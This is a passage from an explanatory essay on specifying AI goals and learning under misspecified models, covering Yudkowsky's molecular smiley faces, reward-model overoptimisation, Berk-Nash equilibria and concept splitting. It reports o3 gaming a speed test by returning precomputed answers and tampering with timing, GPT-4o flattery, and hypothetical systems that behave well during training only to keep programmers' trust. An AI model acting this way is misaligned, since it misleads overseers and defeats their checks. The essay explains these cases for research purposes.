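In an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why training wouldn't correct the mistake. A system early in its development can't make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, it gives a few programmers' frowns little weight compared with the enormous number of tiny smiles it could make.

In the example, a change in price could cause this even if the machine's goal and category boundary stayed the same. Suppose a model face costs a million dollars to make in a laboratory. The machine then spends its budget on people, and its makers see the behaviour they hoped for. If new equipment cuts the price to a tenth of a cent, the machine switches to models.

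This machine behaves well only because it has no better option. A commenter on the essay suggests that a more far-sighted system would behave well mainly to keep its programmers' trust, because the smiles it could earn during training would be trivial compared with those it could make later. That motive requires a system that understands its situation and plans far ahead, whereas a system without those abilities could still switch to an easier way of producing smiles when one became available.

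Even a perfect boundary for "smile" might not prevent failure. Yudkowsky imagines a system that classifies as smiles exactly the expressions Hibbard would, and then wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Its makers' mistake was to choose smiles as the goal, when they cared about smiles only as a sign of happiness. Some readers of the essay found this kind of failure more plausible than molecular faces, and one imagined a machine that drugs the water supply to make everyone content.

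### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In an email to Yudkowsky earlier that year, he had argued that any machine so powerful would recognise expressions better than people do.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell that two images differ by comparing their pixels. But the pixels don't determine whether both images should be classified as smiles, so the machine has to get that information from somewhere else. He thought a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks if trained on the same photographs.

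Hibbard's stronger answer was that a sufficiently intelligent system will learn to classify things as people do *if* it is rewarded for agreeing with them. People disagree about some cases, but hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. He had already revised his proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward. This would help with the ancient Greek photographs, since people could label new kinds of cases as they arose.

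Yudkowsky objected that "agreement" is also a category with counterfeits. A machine that pursued it might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Whether this objection defeats the revised proposal depends on who controls the answers. If people label each new kind of case before the machine acts on it, and the machine can't influence their labels, they will identify the counterfeit. If the machine can produce approval more easily than it can earn it, pursuing agreement has the same problem as pursuing the original category.

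Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in the comments on *Magical Categories* that smiling faces were a poor goal. But he expected a very intelligent machine to form good concepts of happiness, kindness and wisdom from its wide experience, as people do even though they can't define them. He thought engineers could then find those concepts inside the machine and make them its goals.

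Yudkowsky doubted that the machine's most useful concepts would be the ones its makers wanted. An apple can be classified as a red thing, a product of evolution or something to sell, and no amount of intelligence makes one of these the right classification. A machine that studied people to predict them would need a category for whatever makes them approve, which would include bribes, cocaine and persuasive but faulty arguments. He compared this with predicting the actions of Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. The prediction requires knowing what Bob believes, but not whether the diamond is there. Similarly, a machine can predict people from what they think is right without knowing what is right.

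This is a good reason to expect the category "what people approve of", but it doesn't rule out Legg's plan. A machine that has read a lot of moral argument may also represent the difference between approval and justified approval, because people often discuss it. Engineers would still have to find the right concept in the machine and check that they hadn't picked a similar one.

### Language models and the tiny smile

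Language models have since learned much of what Legg expected. The AI researcher Alex Turner, commenting on the essay as TurnTrout, reported that a language model gave the right answer about the molecular smiley face. He also criticised the essay's use of counting, because the number of boundaries that fit the examples doesn't determine which one a learning program will choose. Eight boundaries fit the five kinds of drawing, for example, even if a program always picks the right one.

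Counting shows that the examples alone can't guarantee that a system will learn the right boundary, but Turner is right that it can't show that the system will learn the wrong one. How often systems learn the right boundary is an empirical question, and modern networks have done much better than the essay led readers to expect. Commenters noted that networks have since learned to play chess from records of games, although Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves.

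Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) develops this point using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and people could get its assessments by prompting it. Barnett concludes that human values are easier to specify than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had suggested. He claims that engineers may soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate measure of how good an outcome is. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

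Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about how much a correct answer proves. One argued that a model trained to please human raters would say what they wanted to hear, so Yudkowsky would have predicted its answer about the tiny smile. Others doubted that training makes language models pursue high ratings. On either view, the answer is evidence that the model can classify the case, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if its goal were to get the highest possible score from that model.

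Barnett describes the problem as specifying a function that an agent can optimise *safely*. By that standard, doing as well as an average person on ordinary questions isn't enough. A judge who is wrong about one plan in 10,000 is excellent for someone who asks about a few hundred plans. An agent that searches 100,000 plans for the highest score will almost certainly find one that the judge gets wrong, and will choose it if it scores higher than every good plan. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand much better judgement than people have. People do manage with fallible judges, but those judges seldom face someone who can try 100,000 plans on them before choosing one.

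### What happens when a system searches for high scores

In an early demonstration in 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that an image classifier would label with high confidence. They found images that look like television static to people, but the classifier labelled them as familiar objects, such as a lion, with more than 99 percent confidence. The classifier was accurate on ordinary photographs, and static like this would hardly ever turn up by chance.

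Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the same effect in language models in 2022. Companies often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. To avoid paying people to judge every answer, they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to predict its scores, and selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores for the selected answers kept rising, but the large model's scores typically rose at first and then fell.

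In one method, a language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. The researchers found that the large model's score for that answer, measured as the gain over an unselected answer, roughly follows

gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the small model, and *d* measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write. For this method, *d* is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when picking from about 150 answers, where *d* is 2. Picking from 22,000 answers raises *d* to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75.

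So selection by an imperfect judge can help a lot before it starts to do harm. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more selection before quality fell. But the large model was also a learned judge, so the experiment can't show exactly when people would have noticed the decline.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. People sometimes approve of flattery that does them no good, so a thumbs-up is an imperfect label for a good answer.

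METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on its tasks. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead of doing the work, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the measurement of the program's running time. When METR asked o3 whether users wanted behaviour like this, it answered no. This shows that a system can classify a case correctly and still act on a score that gets the same case wrong. The score came from an ordinary program, so the example isn't evidence about learned reward models.

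### Narrower boundaries and requests for help

Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues discussed several remedies in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). One is to give the agent a *conservative concept*, whose boundary stays close to the known positive examples. An ordinary classifier looks for any boundary that separates smiles from frowns and cats, and a tiny model face may fall on the smiling side. A conservative classifier would also require a smile to be typical, with a normal size, warm skin and a living body. The machine with 1,000 dollars would then have to spend its money on people.

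But a conservative concept also excludes unusual cases that belong. In his exchange with Legg, Yudkowsky mentions the smile of someone with burns over half their face. It is as unusual as a molecular smiley face in some ways, but most people would want to include it. A conservative concept of "patient worth treating" would have excluded the woman in Sapporo, whose temperature was far from typical. So this remedy suits an agent that has to *produce* good examples and can choose ordinary ones, but it is dangerous for an agent that has to decide who gets help.

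Someone also has to decide which features count when judging whether an object is typical. Every new object is unusual in some respect, if only in its exact position or date, so an agent that required a match in every respect would reject them all. If the agent measures only size and shape, it will classify a full-sized plastic face as typical.

Taylor and her colleagues also considered training a system to notice when its examples don't settle a case, and to ask a person. One way is to keep several boundaries that fit the examples and look for cases where they differ. For the drawings with three features, the eight remaining boundaries differ on three kinds of drawing, so three questions to a person would settle them all. A commenter on *Magical Categories* suggests a simpler method, which is to add a third category for anything too far from the training examples.

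The same commenter points out that the system can miss cases that are unusual only in a feature it doesn't record. If people care about colour but the system records only where each object is, an object of the wrong colour in a familiar position will look ordinary, so the system won't ask about it. The rescue agent has this problem if it never measures temperature.

Search makes shared mistakes more serious, because an agent that can't use the cases its boundaries disagree about will look among the rest, which include any case that all of them wrongly accept. If three boundaries each wrongly accept 1 percent of designs, and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly accept only one design in a million. But boundaries learned from the same examples tend to share mistakes. If they share all of them, all three will wrongly accept the same 1 percent, and three boundaries will give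 no more protection than one.

People can also run out of time to answer, or not know the answer. They can reject the tiny smile at once, but a question about Schiavo reopens the argument they had hoped to avoid. The agent can wait for an answer, which is safer if waiting does little harm. But a rescue agent that waits an hour for a reply about a casualty has in effect decided not to help for that hour.

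Another approach limits the search instead of improving the boundary. Taylor has proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, which starts from a set of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, and picks at random from the best 1 percent by its own estimate. If one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster, the quantilizer's chance of picking a disaster is at most 100 times higher, or one in 10,000. An agent that always took the plan with the highest estimate would have no such limit on its risk. The quantilizer gives up some performance, and the guarantee weakens with repetition. After 10,000 independent choices at the maximum risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 percent.

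### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who researched AI safety at Oxford, treats many of these problems as examples of *model splintering*. A concept splinters when an agent moves to a new situation, or to a more detailed model of the world, in which the concept's defining features no longer occur together. Mechanical ventilators splintered "alive" by keeping hearts beating in people whose brains had stopped working. In Yudkowsky's example, smiles, human faces and happy people occur together in the training set, but a molecular smiley face has the smile without the human face or the happy person.

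Armstrong calls extending a concept to the new situation *concept extrapolation*. The agent has to notice that the concept has splintered, work out the possible extensions, and then either choose between them with people's help or act cautiously under all of them. It therefore has to do more than flag a strange case. A useful question would be "Should I count the expression or the person's happiness?", because one answer could settle many cases.

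Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI built a test of the second step. The labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them, and unsmiling faces with "SAD". A system could fit every label by learning either the expression or the word. It also gets unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The system is meant to learn one classifier for expressions and another for words, so that a person can say which one was intended.

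The test gives the system more help than it would have in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the unlabelled images include the combinations that separate the two features. In the scenario, no photograph of a molecular smiley face could exist until one had been made. A system with a good model of the world might imagine such a face and ask about it in advance. But it would have to imagine the face before its search for cheap smiles found it, and the programmers would have to answer before the price of a model face fell below a dollar.

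## When experience corrects a boundary and when it does not

If nobody checks an agent's labels in time, the agent may still learn from the results of its own actions, but the rescue agent doesn't. It leaves all 100 people without a pulse lying in the snow, and none survive, including the ten chilled ones. Its log then lists 100 people labelled "dead", none of whom recovered. A supervisor who compared the labels with the results would find no mistakes.

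The log can't test the rule, because it would look the same if the rule were false. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses: that treatment never revives anyone without a pulse, and that it revives half of the chilled ones. Both imply that untreated people die. If the agent starts out thinking the first hypothesis is 99 times as likely as the second, it will still think so after 10,000 untreated deaths.

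Some doubt isn't enough to get the agent out of this position. If it gives the hopeful hypothesis a 1 percent chance, treating a chilled person is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −9.5, so it treats nobody. An agent that considers only the immediate value of an action won't treat anyone and see the result unless it gives that hypothesis more than a 20 percent chance.

An error like this can last because the agent's choices keep it from seeing the evidence, or because its hypotheses lack the distinction it needs. Giving the agent the logs of a neighbouring service that treats everyone would show which. An agent that has considered both hypotheses will change its mind at the first recovery. But an agent that considers only hypotheses of the form "people without a pulse recover with probability *r*" will conclude from the same logs that *r* is 0.05, and will still treat nobody.

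### The sunrise and the cobras

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, define a *steady state* as one in which an agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and the results of that action don't change those beliefs. The agent then repeats the action forever. In their example, an imaginary tribe prays before every sunrise because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe values a day with prayer at 9 and a day without it at 0, so it never skips prayer. Only a day without prayer could show that the tribe's theory is false, because that theory and the true one make the same prediction for days with prayer.

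Their other example is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. He expected the bounty to improve his situation from −2 to −1. But people bred cobras to collect the money, many snakes escaped, and he ended up at −5. Under his theory this result was impossible, so he abandoned the theory and withdrew the bounty. He had no better grounds for his belief than the tribe had for theirs, but he learned because the action that looked best to him also happened to test his theory.

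The rescue agent is in the tribe's position. If it instead believed that everyone without a pulse could recover, it would be in the governor's position. It would treat all 100 people, and after about 95 of them died it would learn that the belief was wrong. Experience therefore corrects a label that overstates the chance of success more easily than one that makes trying look pointless.

Ordinary updating can't raise a probability of 0, as in the camera example, so Halpern and colleagues give the agent fallback beliefs for each set of theories that might remain consistent with the evidence. The agent switches to a fallback when something happens that its current beliefs rule out. The governor recovers because the example gives him a fallback that includes the true theory, but a real governor might not have one.

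Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent will reach a steady state if chance plays no part in the world and the agent's theories and fallbacks include the truth. There are finitely many theories, and each change of mind rules out at least one for good. But the steady state can still be wrong, like the tribe's.

### Settling on the closest wrong hypothesis

A *misspecified model* is a set of hypotheses that doesn't contain the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, an agent with such a model that updates correctly on more and more data ends up concentrating its probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version of this result for much larger sets of hypotheses.

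The distance in these results is *relative entropy*. If an event has true probability *p* and a hypothesis gives it probability *q*, the distance is

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the extra penalty, in bits per case, that a forecaster incurs by using *q* instead of *p*. It was 0.213 bits for the agent that gave everyone a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery when the true rate was 5 percent.

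Suppose an agent sees the results of treating everyone, but considers only two recovery rates, 1 percent and 20 percent. The true rate is still 5 percent, so both hypotheses are false. The distance from the true rate is 0.060 bits for 1 percent and 0.136 bits for 20 percent. If the agent starts with even odds and sees five recoveries among 100 people, the odds on 1 percent become about 190 to 1. After ten recoveries among 200 people, the odds are about 37,000 to 1.

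The closest hypothesis need not lead to the best decision, because relative entropy measures how badly a hypothesis predicts, not what the agent gains or loses by acting on it. If treatment costs 2, treating everyone is worth 5 − 2 = 3 per person. An agent convinced of the 1 percent rate values treatment at 1 − 2 = −1 per person and treats nobody. The 20 percent hypothesis is further from the truth, but an agent that believed it would treat everyone, which is the right policy for the group.

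Berk also found that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's beliefs need not settle. Suppose someone keeps tossing a fair coin, and the agent thinks it lands heads either 25 or 75 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on 75 percent by three, and each tail divides them by three. Whenever heads are five ahead, the agent is 243 to 1 in favour of 75 percent. Later tails will reverse this, and the agent will keep moving between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

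The same theory describes the agent that allows only one recovery rate for everyone without a pulse. It settles on 5 percent, and with 10,000 cases it knows this figure to within about half a percentage point. But it still loses 0.186 bits per person because it doesn't distinguish people by temperature. Its growing confidence in the average is justified, but it isn't evidence that the category is a good one.

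### When actions determine the data

Berk's learner only watches. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents whose data depend on what they do. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs are limited to the hypotheses that best fit the results of those actions. For a single agent, the misfit of a hypothesis *h* is

K(*h*) = Σ *s*(*a*) × D(*a*, *h*)

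Here *s*(*a*) is how often the agent takes action *a*, and D(*a*, *h*) is the relative entropy between the true results of that action and the results that *h* predicts. An action the agent never takes has weight 0, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about it and still fit perfectly. For example, the hypothesis that treatment never works fits perfectly if the agent never treats anyone.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if such learners' behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind. If the hypotheses include the truth, the equilibrium is *self-confirming*, which means the agent is right about the results of the actions it takes and can be wrong only about those it doesn't take. Otherwise, the agent can be wrong even about the results of actions it takes every day.

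One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students. Each performance is independent of the last, so a better one usually follows a poor one whatever the instructor says. The instructor believes that each performance equals the previous one plus some effect of the feedback and some noise. Students tend to improve after criticism and get worse after praise, so the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

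The instructor then criticises some good performances too, and refrains from criticising the rest only to protect a reputation for honesty. Suppose that the instructor loses about 1.8 units of reputation by criticising a performance one standard deviation above average, and that an improvement of one standard deviation is worth 1 unit. Esponda and Pouzo's formula then implies that the instructor will criticise 84 percent of performances. The instructor uses both kinds of feedback and sees all the results, so no evidence is hidden. If the instructor's hypotheses allowed the last performance to have less influence on the next, the instructor would learn that feedback has no effect.

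A coarse category can cause the same trouble. Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who wrongly assumes that a seller's asking price is unrelated to value. Suppose half the cars on a market are bad and half are good. Owners of bad cars ask 4 for a car worth 3 to the buyer, and owners of good cars ask 8 for a car worth 9. The buyer makes an offer without seeing the car, and the owner accepts if the offer is at least the asking price. The average car is worth 6 and half the owners would accept 4, so the buyer expects an offer of 4 to yield 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. In fact only owners of bad cars accept, so the average result is 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5.

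Here the buyer sees every asking price and later learns every car's value, and is right about both the average price and the average value. But the single category "cars" leaves out the fact that good cars cost more. More generally, Esponda and Pouzo show that people who sort situations into coarse classes and assume the differences within a class don't matter can act on correct class averages and never discover their mistake.

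This buyer would do better with less information. If it saw the value only of cars it bought, every value it saw would be 3, and it would stop offering 4. The extra data about good cars misleads it because it has no hypothesis that connects value with price.

### Learners that never settle

A misspecified learner may also keep changing its behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. The seller believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that are too shallow. After a long time at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price and so a revenue of 100, and the seller raises the price. Sales at the high price are poor, and every line that fits them implies that the low price earns more, so the seller lowers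 the price again. In equilibrium the seller believes that both prices earn the same and charges 10 one time in 36, which loses only about 2 percent of revenue.

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right and either wins or loses. It thinks that one side wins 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually win 50 percent of the time. When the agent keeps choosing right, its results are what it would expect if left were the better side, so it eventually switches. The same then happens on the left, and it keeps switching forever. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, also note that such learners' actions sometimes fail to converge. So an agent that keeps changing its mind may have the wrong set of hypotheses rather than too little data.

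### Agents that doubt their own models

A real car buyer would probably notice losing money on a plan that should have made a profit. The buyer in the theory doesn't, because updating only compares the hypotheses with one another and doesn't test whether all of them are bad.

The master's thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026, ETH Zurich) studies agents that do suspect this. Such an agent has models it can defend, but also considers departures from them. For each departure, it works out what an action would be worth and adds a penalty that grows with the departure's distance from the model. It then values the action at the lowest result, including the model's own. Suppose a rescue agent's model gives chilled people a 0.25 chance of recovery, which makes treatment worth 15. The agent also considers the possibility that they have no chance, which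 would make treatment worth −10, or −5 after adding a penalty of 5. It therefore values treatment at −5 and leaves people untreated, which is worth 0 for certain.

An agent that trusted its model would have treated them and learned from the results. Doubt can therefore preserve an error when the familiar action is the safe one. But Formenti finds that more aversion to uncertainty doesn't always allow more self-confirming behaviour. Better feedback has a more reliable effect in this theory, because it leaves fewer sets of actions that agents could keep repeating while holding beliefs their feedback can't contradict.

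Halpern and colleagues make an agent more willing to experiment by adding a different kind of doubt. The agent estimates how likely an action is to produce something it can't foresee, and how valuable that surprise would be. If it thinks treatment has a 2 percent chance of producing a surprise worth 1,000, and otherwise expects to lose 10, treatment is worth 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × (−10) = 10.2. The agent will therefore treat someone even though, under its current theory, it is sure that treatment fails.

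The agent has to guess both numbers. It can't derive them from its theory because, by assumption, it can't describe what it would discover. It can lower the 2 percent after many treatments without a surprise. But if it sets the value of surprises too high, it will give up a lot to try treatments and learn nothing from them.

### Finding a missing distinction

Mixed results can give an agent a more specific reason to doubt a category. If the same action on the same kind of object has different effects, the agent may be ignoring a difference between the cases. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that uses this idea to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, while a separate statistical layer counts the actual outcomes.

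The layer groups observations by type of object, action and context, where the context includes such things as which objects are nearby. For each group, it estimates the probability of an effect *e* as

*q*(*e*) = (1 + *n*ₑ)/(*m* + *n*)

Here *n*ₑ is how often the effect has occurred in the group, *n* is the number of observations, and *m* is the number of different effects. Adding 1 prevents an effect that hasn't happened yet from getting a probability of 0. The group's uncertainty is H(*q*)/log₂ *m*, where H is the entropy in bits. This uncertainty is 1 if all effects look equally likely, and close to 0 if one effect nearly always occurs.

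In a worked example from Courtis and colleagues, a player tries to move right ten times, moving six times and staying put four times. The layer evaluates splitting the attempts by whether there was a wall on the right.

| Attempts to move right | Moved | Stayed put | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| No wall on the right | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Wall on the right | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |

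The average uncertainty after the split, weighted by the number of attempts, is 0.59. The split easily meets the system's criteria for splits of this kind, which require that uncertainty fall by at least 0.05 and that at least one of the new groups have three or more observations, 95 percent of them with the same effect.

The remaining 0.59 is due to the small number of attempts. With 60 moves and 40 failures, the uncertainty would be 0.97 before the split and 0.14 after it. A group with a single observation also has a high uncertainty, 0.92, although its results can't be mixed. To distinguish mixed groups from small ones, the layer multiplies uncertainty by the number of observations when selecting groups to split. The ten attempts then score 9.8, and the single observation scores 0.92.

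The system can't tell from a high score what is wrong. The context may lack a fact, such as the presence of a wall, or the system may have put two kinds of object, such as movable blocks and fixed walls, under one type. It may also have confused one object with another between frames. So it has to try specific repairs, and it checks any new program against the transitions it has recorded.

The same formula would reveal the rescue agent's problem. After 100 untreated deaths, the uncertainty for "pulseless, leave" is 0.08, so that group looks well understood. The uncertainty for "pulseless, treat" is 1 because the agent has no observations of it. An agent that explored where its uncertainty was greatest would treat someone. Suppose it treats all 100, and five of the ten chilled people recover. The uncertainty is then 0.32, and dividing the group by temperature lowers it to 0.18, enough to accept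 the split. The agent would still have to decide what the new categories are worth to it. If it never recorded temperature, it could see that the results were mixed but could not divide them.

### The games with and without the layer

Courtis and colleagues ran the system on 25 public games, with and without the statistical layer, and scored how efficiently it completed levels compared with human players. The full system scored 78.40 and completed 160 of 183 levels. Without the statistical layer, it scored 58.16 and completed 126. In several games, the reduced system kept rearranging familiar objects and never tested the interaction it needed.

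The layer also shows the player which actions it has hardly tried, so the 20 points don't measure only the value of finding missing distinctions. Another experiment comes closer to separating these two effects. It gave each version the same 757 recorded actions from one game, so neither could gain by exploring. Programs written with the layer's help correctly predicted 83.9 percent of new transitions on average, compared with 71.6 percent for those written without it. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely from run to run.

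In that experiment, the full system accepted fewer than one new distinction per run on average. A version that kept no written notes accepted 2.4, but predicted only 66.9 percent of new transitions. So a split can fit the cases an agent has already seen without improving its predictions about new ones.

Random exploration didn't make up for removing the layer. The researchers also tested a version without the layer that abandoned a new plan 10 percent of the time and headed for a random object instead. With 400 actions per game, this version scored 39.5, compared with 53.0 for the version with neither the layer nor random exploration and 66.0 for the full system.

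### Chance or a missing distinction

OPINE-World assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. This is true of the games, so mixed results there must mean that the system has missed something. The assumption would be a mistake in the rescue example. After the agent splits the pulseless by temperature, five of the ten chilled people have recovered and five have died, so their group has an uncertainty of 1. Each of them had an even chance of recovering, so there may be no further difference to find.

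An agent that kept looking for an acceptable way to split the ten chilled people would probably find one by chance. Whether someone was born in the first half of the year, for example, has nothing to do with recovery and is true of each person with probability one half. A yes-or-no fact like this would pass the system's test about 6 percent of the time. If the agent tried 20 such facts, it would have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one that passed. It might then stop treating some people because of when they were born.

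More data would protect the agent, since an irrelevant fact would almost never pass the test for a split with 100 chilled people. The agent could also require a split to improve predictions for people whose data weren't used to choose it. Courtis and colleagues say their system would need to predict probabilities instead of single outcomes to work in a world with chance.

The opposite mistake is to attribute mixed results to chance too soon. Before it records temperatures, the rescue agent could attribute the five recoveries to luck, and this would fit everything it knew. Failing to find a difference, however long the agent searches, doesn't prove that none exists. But an agent doesn't always need to know whether the results are due to chance. With a soft label that gives chilled people a 0.5 probability, it values treatment at 40 and treats them, whether the 0.5 comes from chance or from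 something it hasn't measured.

### What it costs to find out

Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent will meet enough later cases to use what it learns. Treating a randomly chosen person without a pulse loses 5 units of utility on average. If the rescue agent treats 50 of them, it loses about 250 and has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one recovery. Compared with treating nobody, knowing the temperature distinction gains 4 for each later casualty without a pulse. If a recovery leads the agent to the distinction, the expected gain makes up for the trial's loss after about 70 more of these casualties, so an agent near the end of its last season would do better to keep the error.

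One recovery refutes "beyond help" but doesn't show that temperature is the reason. Two recoveries are stronger evidence that it is, because if temperature were irrelevant, the chance that both survivors came from the chilled tenth of the group would be about 1 percent.

If the agent already suspects that temperature matters, it can learn with a far smaller expected loss. It could treat just four chilled people, with a 94 percent chance that at least one would recover. Under its old belief, the agent would expect to lose 40, but it would actually gain 160 on average, because these are the people it should have been treating.

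An agent can also waste exploration on differences that don't matter. In one of the 25 games, OPINE-World investigated something unrelated to the goal, and in seven the layer made no meaningful difference to what the system discovered. Courtis and colleagues point out that an agent often can't know in advance which uncertainties are relevant. A rescue agent that tried to explain every difference among its casualties might delay urgent treatment while it learned why some have frostbite on the left hand.

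The agent may not have to run the trial itself. Kano and colleagues' report on the woman in Sapporo is enough to refute the rule that nobody without a pulse can recover, and it gives her temperature. An agent that can read such reports, and has somewhere to record the new information, can correct this boundary before it treats anyone.

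## What becomes of a utility function when its categories are replaced

A rescue agent that reads about the woman in Sapporo can split its category "pulseless" into warm and chilled, but it still has to decide what each new category is worth to it, because its utility function only assigns numbers to the old ones. An agent can also learn that an old category doesn't correspond to anything in the world, so the number assigned to it isn't the value of anything real.

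### Splitting a category

*Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theory of choice to agents whose concepts change, covering both coarse and restricted awareness. For example, a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power plant on an island may overlook the direction a tsunami could come from, or never think of a tsunami at all.

Dietrich proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms, adapted from Savage's, maximises expected utility before and after each change. It also follows three rules when it revises its numbers:

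1. The probabilities of events that it could already describe keep their ratios to one another.
2. The utilities of outcomes that it could already describe change only in scale and starting point, as temperatures do when someone converts them from Celsius to Fahrenheit.
3. Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, always keep exactly the same probabilities.

The first rule resembles reverse Bayesianism, a 2013 result by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Suppose a rescuer thinks a missing climber is unhurt with probability 0.3, injured with probability 0.2 and dead with probability 0.5. The rescuer then realizes that the climber may never have left home, and gives that a probability of 0.1. The other probabilities shrink to 0.27, 0.18 and 0.45, so "unhurt" is still one and a half times as likely as "injured". This reverses ordinary updating, which removes possibilities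 and scales up the rest.

In Karni and Vierø's model, only probabilities change. Dietrich finds that utilities may have to change too, within the limits of the second rule. One of his examples is an agent that scores outcomes by rank. A rescue agent that does this might give 1 to "dead", 2 to "disabled", 3 to "injured" and 4 to "unhurt". Suppose an operation would give an injured person a 70 percent chance of full recovery and a 30 percent chance of death. The operation is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, so the agent prefers it to leaving the person injured, which is worth 3.

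Now the agent splits "disabled" into two grades, which makes five ranks, so "injured" is worth 4 and "unhurt" is worth 5. The operation is worth 3.8, less than "injured", so the agent no longer wants it. But the operation never leaves anyone disabled, so splitting that category should have made no difference. This revision breaks the second rule because the gap between "dead" and "injured" was twice the gap between "injured" and "unhurt", and is now three times as large.

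### What the new categories are worth

Suppose the rescue agent's task ends when it hands people over to a hospital, so "pulseless on arrival" is one of the outcomes in its model. It assigns a utility of 0 to "pulseless", 50 to "disabled", 80 to "injured" and 100 to "unhurt". It then splits "pulseless" into warm and chilled. Under Dietrich's rules, it can keep the other three utilities and give the two new outcomes any values. A value of 50 for a chilled person would reflect their even chance of full recovery. The rules also allow −200, or 0, which would preserve the old error.

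Dietrich doesn't require an agent to value a coarse outcome at the average of its parts, so the agent can value it above all of them. Someone might value being "rich" at 10, then distinguish "very rich" from "moderately rich" and value each at 8. Averaging would rule this out, because an average can't be higher than every value that goes into it. Dietrich asks why someone who could weigh up the finer outcomes so carefully would have failed to think of them in the first place.

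Requiring the new values to average to the old one wouldn't determine them anyway. Suppose the agent had valued "pulseless" at 5, and nine-tenths of pulseless people are warm. The average is 5 if the agent values warm people at 0 and chilled ones at 50, but also if it values both at 5, or warm people at −5 and chilled ones at 95. The average is also a useful guide only if the old value was right. An agent that valued "pulseless" at 0 because it thought everyone in the category was beyond help should abandon that number when it learns that some of them can be helped. If it kept 0 as the average and valued chilled people at 50, it would have to value warm ones at about −5.6.

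So an agent that valued only the old label has no basis for assigning utilities to the categories that replace it. An agent that also values people going home alive can work out the utility of a chilled casualty from their chance of doing so.

Splitting a category can also change beliefs. The first rule fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of events that the agent does not split. Dietrich imagines someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely. They then split "war" into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, find each implausible, and conclude that war is unlikely. His rules permit this change of mind, even though only the description has changed. He also defines a stronger rule that would forbid it by requiring an event to have the same probability however the agent describes it.

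### Ontological crises

Splitting one category leaves the rest of the model in place, but a bigger change can remove the things that the utility function refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but it no longer has a way to calculate utilities.

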